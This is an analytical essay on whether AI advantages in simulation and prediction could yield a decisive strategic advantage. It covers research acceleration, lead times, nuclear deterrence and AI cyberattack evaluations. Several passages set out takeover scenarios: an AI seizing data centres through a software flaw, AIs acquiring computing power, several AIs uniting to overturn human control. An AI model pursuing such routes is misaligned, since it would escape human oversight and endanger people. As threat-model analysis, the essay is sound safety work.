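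With backup parts, an AI would not need perfect predictions to build something complicated at the first attempt. Suppose a machine has 20 essential parts, each of which works as predicted 95% of the time. The first prototype has only a 36% chance of working. If every part has a backup that fails independently, the chance rises to 95%.

But a backup doesn't protect against a mistake that it shares. If a simulator is wrong about how a metal behaves at high temperatures, a backup part made from the same metal will fail too. Centuries of further simulation would not reveal the error if every run used the same wrong assumption. The AI could use different materials and methods for its backups, but it would have to know roughly where its simulator was unreliable.

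Sceptics also point out that this argument needs a lot to be true at once, such as plentiful computing power, accurate simulations and an AI that can work without human help. Its supporters reply that these are not independent, because an AI good enough to do research alone could probably also improve its simulators and use its computers more efficiently. That is a fair objection to simply multiplying the probabilities together, but those improvements wouldn't provide missing data about the physical world.

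Better prediction could shorten some of the tests that nobody can skip. Amodei argues that clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need a large trial to detect any benefit. A drug with twice the effect generally needs a trial with about a quarter as many patients. If simulation helped chemists find much more effective drugs, the trials would be smaller and easier to complete, but they would still have to last long enough to reveal side effects that develop slowly.

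### Research whose experiments are already digital

Research on AI avoids many of these delays. A company can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, without waiting for anything to grow in a dish or arrive in the post. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital work like this, and calls such work an exception to the argument about slow experiments.

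Simulation is therefore less useful in the field where a takeoff would probably start. An engineer can test a simulated bridge instead of building a real one, but a training run is already a computation. To learn the result sooner, a company needs either more computing power or a way to predict the result without doing the whole run.

AI developers already predict some results of large training runs from smaller ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next word in a text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Forecasts like this let a company reject bad ideas without training a full-size model. They are less dependable for particular skills, which may not improve as smoothly as overall accuracy.

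Computing power is therefore the main experimental bottleneck in AI research. Eth and Davidson identify two ways this bottleneck could prevent explosive progress in AI software. First, a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once. If a company goes from 1,000 human researchers to a million AI researchers without buying more chips, each researcher gets one-thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

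Second, training a new model can take months. If each generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly the AIs thought between runs.

Eth and Davidson think that better algorithms could overcome both obstacles, because they have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If each generation halved the time needed to train the next, the runs would take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on, for a total of less than six months. This argument has the same form as Yudkowsky's speed-doubling argument but doesn't require new chips. It also has a similar weakness, because a company may prefer to use its gains to train a more capable model in three months rather than an equally capable one in six weeks.

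People can be a bottleneck too. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a post about Anthropic's productivity that led to a discussion of how much researchers gain from faster coding. If they spend half their time coding and the rest of their work can't be sped up, even instant coding will only double their output. As with decision cycles, the slow steps set the limit, but here they are meetings and judgement rather than concrete.

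### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

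The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

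METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

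Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR saw that evidence and still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. This gap in public knowledge is serious because, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the degree to which AI speeds up AI research is the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability.

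By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon, the model covered by that month's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

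Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded more impressed in an interview published on November 29. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. METR and Google DeepMind tracked different indices of capability at different companies, and Kavukcuoglu offered a judgement about causes but no measurement to compare with theirs. AI could also have helped Google DeepMind a great deal without accelerating its progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help to maintain the same pace.

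A doubling in the rate of progress fits Christiano's view well, since he expects AI to speed up research noticeably before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's scenario, which could start with a similar period of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that neither computing power nor the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck. METR's finding makes the extrapolation more believable for the next year, but it covers one company and doesn't show how soon AI could speed up research in chemistry or medicine.

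None of this evidence isolates the contribution of simulation, either. METR's 80% covers everything AI does for Anthropic's researchers, including writing code, analysing results and suggesting experiments. An AI that finds a bug in an hour instead of a day speeds up research without simulating anything. To measure what simulation adds, a company could give some of its research teams better forecasts of how large training runs will turn out, then compare how many large runs each team needs to achieve the same improvement.

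## When would a lead in prediction be decisive?

A lead in prediction is decisive only if rivals can't match or neutralise it, and the leader uses it to gain control before they catch up. If AI doubled the speed of research at every leading company, for example, none of them would gain on the others.

### Why a small lead may not be enough

Takahashi argues that a small lead in prediction would not normally lead to domination. He considers rivals with roughly similar amounts of material and energy, because an agent with vastly more of either could win without predicting much. The best predictor among such rivals has an advantage, but the work needed to solve many prediction problems grows much faster than the problems do, since one more opponent or decision can multiply it. He concludes that extra computing power generally brings only a logarithmic benefit. An AI would therefore need orders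 of magnitude more computing power than any rival to be sure that none could outwit it.

If each decision has ten options, an AI with twice its rival's computing power can look only 0.3 decisions further ahead.

Takahashi considers two ways to get such a lead. The AI could take over most of the world's computers, or it could keep rebuilding its own hardware so that its initial lead grew exponentially. Taking over most of the computers may not meet his own standard. An AI with 90% of the world's computing power, facing one rival with the other 10%, has only nine times as much, which is worth less than one extra decision. It would need about 99.9% to be 1,000 times ahead. (Of course, an AI with nine-tenths of the world's computers could do a lot with them besides predicting its rival.)

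But the benefit of computing power grows faster than logarithmically for problems where the computation needed grows only as a power of the problem's size, such as the approximate calculations that chemists use.

Takahashi's strict definition of a decisive advantage also requires the AI to predict its whole environment, including accidental disturbances. Under Bostrom's looser definition, an AI could dominate the world and still be vulnerable to moves its rivals never thought of.

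### When a small edge is enough

Seeing slightly further ahead can sometimes decide a contest. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes traps in which a move looks attractive until its consequences appear several decisions later. For example, an army might move its supplies to a convenient port and discover too late that the enemy can cut the only road out.

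Suppose a trap's danger appears six decisions ahead. An AI that can look six decisions ahead can set the trap for a rival that can look only four ahead. With three plausible options per decision, looking two decisions further requires only nine times the computing power. A modest lead is therefore very valuable at this threshold, but looking eight decisions ahead would add nothing if there were no deeper traps to set.

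A rival that knows it can't predict as far ahead can still protect itself. It can keep supplies in several places, refuse offers that look too good, or make some choices at random. These precautions cost money and mean missing some opportunities, but the rival can take them without foreseeing a specific trap.

Small advantages can also compound, but only up to a limit. Suppose an AI and its rival start with equal resources, and the AI doubles its resources every 10 months while the rival takes 12. After five years, the AI has twice as much as the rival. To have about 1,000 times as much, it would have to double 60 times, multiplying its resources by about a billion billion. It would run out of energy and materials long before that. If it doubled twice as often as its rival, it would need only 20 doublings, a millionfold increase. A slightly faster-growing AI might still win a war with only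 two or four times its rival's resources, but it could not count on compounding for the overwhelming lead that Takahashi requires.

### A chance lead that becomes permanent

Takahashi allows that an AI that gets far ahead by luck might use its advantage to make the lead permanent before its rivals recover, by acquiring resources or technology. He compares this to a "frozen accident", a chance event whose results become fixed. Such a lead would be an important exception to his assumption that inventions eventually spread and that temporary imbalances of power fade.

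For example, an AI might be the first to find a flaw in software that most data centres use. If the owners need a week to fix the flaw, the AI has a week to take over their computers. If it can keep control of those computers afterwards, it doesn't have to stay ahead of everyone at finding flaws.

A lead in prediction may be harder to keep than to gain. The owners of the computers the AI runs on could switch them off and reinstall the software, which would end its lead. The lead is more likely to last if the AI uses it to produce something that rivals can't take away, such as a secret design for much better chips and the factory to make them.

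Takahashi expects autonomous AIs to generally seek computing power and sensors, because better predictions help with almost any goal. If he is right, an AI that gained a lead by luck would probably try to extend it unless its designers had found a way to limit that tendency.

### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

How much an AI can do with a lead depends on how long the lead lasts. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project enough time to gain a decisive advantage. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

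Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it became 100 times faster, so would a lead of about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

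Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a single project would have to invent things faster than everyone else combined. He argued that the project can use all the ideas others publish while keeping its own secret, so it can know more than any rival even if the rest of the world produces far more ideas in total. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

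The historical comparison may exaggerate what technology can do by itself. Critics objected that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, its tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the economies around it could not have supplied enough. An AI company similarly depends on other people's chips and electricity.

By Kokotajlo's own figures, the lead is also smaller than he suggests. He imagines a project whose lead narrows to six months and compares this with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years of progress. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

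### The flaw in the argument

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (the initials stand for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has *G* ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains *v* ideas a year, the lead time is

*L* = *G* / *v*.

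When everyone's research speeds up, *v* rises, so the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead.

Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project relies on its own secret ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in time becomes much shorter.

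The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on who speeds up.

| What speeds up tenfold | Ideas only the leader has | Ideas the rival gains per year | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 10 | 3 years |
| Everyone, mainly through public ideas | 40 | 100 | About 5 months |
| Everyone, through their own secret ideas | 300 | 100 | 3 years |
| Only the leader | 300 | 10 | 30 years |

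Tenfold faster progress reduces the lead that Kokotajlo thinks is necessary from 30 years to three. But if the progress is mainly public, it also reduces the leader's actual lead from three years to about five months, which is still little more than a tenth of the necessary lead.

Kokotajlo now thinks this effect makes a decisive advantage less likely the more projects share in the takeoff, but he has not ruled one out. He thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also suggests that a company would not have to fight a government, because it might use its technology to gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

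Actual lead times in AI are short. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that, in 2025, models anyone could download were six to ten months behind the best models at cyberattack tasks. The gap then narrowed, though the institute warns that downloadable models may not match the best models' more recent jumps in ability. If everyone's research became ten times faster and the gap in ability stayed the same, a six-month lead would shrink to about 18 days.

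### Theft, imitation, trade and coalitions

Theft can end a lead much sooner. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI research, because they still depend on people infiltrating organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its atomic bomb four years after the United States. Stealing a simulator might be much quicker, because rivals with suitable chips could run the copied weights immediately, whereas the Soviets still had to build factories and find uranium after stealing the bomb designs. But the rivals might lack the leader's live sensor data and so forecast less accurately.

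Rivals can also make the same discovery independently. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a major encryption method that British intelligence invented and kept secret for years before outside researchers discovered and published it. They think AI might make technological secrets harder to keep, because a good enough AI could work them out from the laws of physics or mathematics. If so, hiding a simulator in a secure building would not stop another AI from finding the same shortcuts.

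If the leader sells its technology, rivals can study it, but if it sells nothing, it may run out of money. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it. Critics replied that such losses would be harder to sustain in an economy growing many times faster, since competitors that sold their inventions would soon have much more to invest. A company could partly avoid this problem by selling forecasts while keeping the simulator secret, as Google sells advertising around its search results without publishing its algorithms. Rivals might still learn a lot by collecting enough forecasts.

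Rivals can form a coalition and pool their resources to help them catch up. Ten rivals that each have a tenth of the leader's computing power can match it together. Kokotajlo doubts that such a coalition would form easily, because AI research relies on small groups of talented people who talk to one another in person. A large coalition would also be easier for the leader to spy on, but the coalition could make up for that by refusing to sell the leader chips, energy or data.

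Rivals may not have to match the leader. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that countering a new technology usually takes less time than dominating the world with it. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. During such a delay, others can use the same science to protect themselves.

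A leader has to complete its plan before rivals match its abilities, and before they notice the plan and find a way to stop it. A project that is five years ahead will still fail if its plan takes three years and rivals can block it in two.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country with nuclear weapons may still be able to destroy its opponent's cities even if it is behind in every other technology. An article in Lawfare argues that nuclear deterrence is therefore more important than anything else in the race to build artificial general intelligence, including the AI itself.

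Deterrence depends on a country's ability to launch a *second strike*, which is retaliation after a nuclear attack. To prevent one, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and missile silo, cut off the orders to fire, or shoot down whatever was launched. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why they doubt that AI would make any of these methods reliable enough.

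Their most important point about fast simulation is that an attacker can't rehearse on the real target, because testing malicious software on another country's nuclear command network could look like the start of an attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, which could be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. A simulator that ran 1,000 times faster would allow more practice, but it would not reveal a backup radio that the attacker didn't know about.

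The attacker also needs almost every part of the attack to work, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an AI had a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 60% chance of finding them all. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) gives the similar example of a 95% effective first strike against 600 warheads, which would leave 30.

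Winter-Levy describes an opposing view, long held by the American government, that limiting the damage is worthwhile even if some missiles get through, because losing two cities is much less terrible than losing 20. On this view, a country with a 95% effective first strike could make more credible threats, even if it never carried them out.

The country under threat would also respond, perhaps by hiding launchers under netting, building decoys, or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Many of these measures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. Some retaliation plans don't need a surviving government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically.

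Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that those who have an advantage may not use it. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because of ethical and political concerns. An AI acting for itself might have no such concerns. It might also not care about losing cities, so the usual threat of retaliation would deter it less. But it would still have reason to worry about losing the power stations and data centres that kept it running.

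### The case that deterrence could fail

The best reply comes from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which argues that a disarming first strike has been prohibitively expensive but not physically impossible. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. The country building missiles can add another for less than it costs to stop it. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other country still paid $1 million for a missile, the country building interceptors would have the advantage.

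Much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from design, testing and paperwork, which AI could increasingly do. Pimpale thinks a leading country could afford large networks of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer version of the argument, counts the ability to disable every rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable damage as a decisive strategic advantage.

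This also weakens the objection that a first strike can't be rehearsed. A country could test its sensors on its own submarines and its interceptors on its own missiles, then use the results to correct its simulations. It still couldn't be sure how an enemy's submarines or decoys would behave, but with interceptors, its first strike wouldn't have to be perfect.

Interceptors would have to be extremely reliable, though. If 30 warheads survived the first strike, interceptors that each had a 90% chance of success would stop all 30 only about 4% of the time. At 99% each, the chance would rise to 74%. Pimpale's price example is also optimistic. It requires the cost of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, even before counting any cheap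 decoys the attacker added.

Rivals would also see thousands of satellites going up and have time to respond. Pimpale acknowledges they could build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI, or try to negotiate a treaty. Winter-Levy worries more about an AI that suddenly gets better at analysing data a country already collects. It might locate mobile launchers in existing satellite images without anyone else knowing it could. This is probably the most dangerous way better prediction could weaken deterrence, because the country wouldn't have to build anything rivals could see.

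How long such an opportunity lasted would depend on whether AI improved faster than other countries adapted. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, while navies might still be introducing submarines designed before 2030. But exploring the ocean would take as long as before, so researchers could achieve that pace only if simulation replaced most tests at sea.

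Abrupt progress could also provoke an attack on the leader. According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that expects its rival to improve gradually has little reason to start a war over it. If it expects the rival to gain overwhelming power very soon, attacking first may seem less dangerous than waiting. An AI with a good simulator might predict such an attack, but it would still need a way to prevent it.

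### Computer networks are easier to rehearse

An attacker that knows the layout of a computer network can often build an almost exact copy that runs the same software, and can fail thousands of times on it without alerting anyone. Faster simulation is much more useful against computer networks than against submarines.

AI systems are already good at attacking unfamiliar networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had given the network stronger security than its earlier ones and had not deliberately left a way in. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what public users could do.

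The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the AI a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Real targets can be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of a test that used real software and hardware.

An attacker can rehearse on a copy of a network, but the copy may leave out a forgotten computer or an employee who notices that something is wrong. The network's owner has a better copy than any attacker, because the owner knows the layout and can keep the copy up to date. With similar AI, the owner could find and repair many weaknesses first. The attacker's advantage is greatest when it gets a new model before the owner does, or when the owner is slow to make repairs.

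Breaking into a network could give an AI more computing power, money or secret information, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, as Takahashi describes. The break-in would not by itself give the AI control of the world. Nuclear command networks are less promising targets because an outsider rarely knows enough about them to make a good copy.

### Three hypothetical cases

In the following cases, the result depends on what the AI has to predict and how quickly others can respond. All times are invented and measured from when the AI begins to carry out its plan.

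| | Lone leader | Similar rivals | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must predict | Materials and machines | Other AIs | Officials and voters |
| Time the plan takes | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| Time rivals need to match the AI | 3 years | 1 month | 1 year |
| Time rivals need to notice and block the plan | 9 months | 1 month | 2 years |

Suppose only one AI has found reliable shortcuts for simulating materials and machines. It can simulate ten years of wear on a new engine in a day, a real-time factor of about 3,650, and its predictions agree with laboratory tests. The first two steps of the argument therefore hold. The third also holds, because the AI uses its simulations to invent better sensors, drones and interceptors.

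Existing factories can make these inventions in six months. Rivals would need nine months to block the plan and three years to match the AI's abilities, so the AI finishes before they can do either. If the new weapons also prevent nuclear retaliation, all five steps hold and the AI gains a decisive advantage.

That last condition is very demanding, because the AI must trust interceptors that it has never used against a real attack. If even a few warheads are likely to get through, its rivals can still deter it, and the fourth step fails. It also fails if the factories need a year instead of six months and rivals need only nine months to protect themselves. The rivals can then block the plan before it is complete, even if the AI is three years ahead in simulation.

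**Several AIs with similar simulators.** Four AIs each control a quarter of the world's computing power. All of them can simulate machines quickly and accurately, and benefit from doing so. The first three steps hold for each AI's work on machines, but the fourth fails because the others can match any gain within a month. The AIs also have difficulty predicting each other, since they react as quickly as they think.

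Suppose three of the AIs unite against the fourth. Together they have three times its computing power, but if each decision has ten options, that lets them look only about half a decision further ahead. If they won, it would more likely be because they had more factories and weapons than because they predicted better.

A lucky discovery could still put one AI ahead of the others. If it found a way to take over their computers in a week, it might finish before they recovered. The fourth and fifth steps would then hold because of that discovery, even though the AI's simulator was no better than the others'.

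A balance of power between AIs might not be much safer for people. In his review, Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which four powerful AI systems join to overturn human control. Together they could have a decisive advantage over humanity, even though none of them would have one over the other three.

**A slow plan that depends on people.** Suppose an AI is a year ahead of everyone else, and its simulator predicts machines extremely well. To carry out its plan, it must win three separate votes in a legislature and then spend several years building factories. If it has an 80% chance of predicting each vote correctly, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of predicting all three. The first step holds, but the second fails for the part of the plan that depends on politics.

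The AI could partly make up for this by changing its approach after each vote. If it lost the first, it could offer a compromise before the second. But the fifth step would still fail, because the AI's rivals would have equally good AI after one year and could block the plan after two, with three years of construction still to go. The AI might make its owner very rich in the meantime, but it would not dominate the world.

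Running the simulator 1,000 times faster would not bring any of those dates forward, but finding a better plan might. If the AI could buy suitable factories and be ready in ten months, and if it won the votes, it would finish before its rivals caught up.
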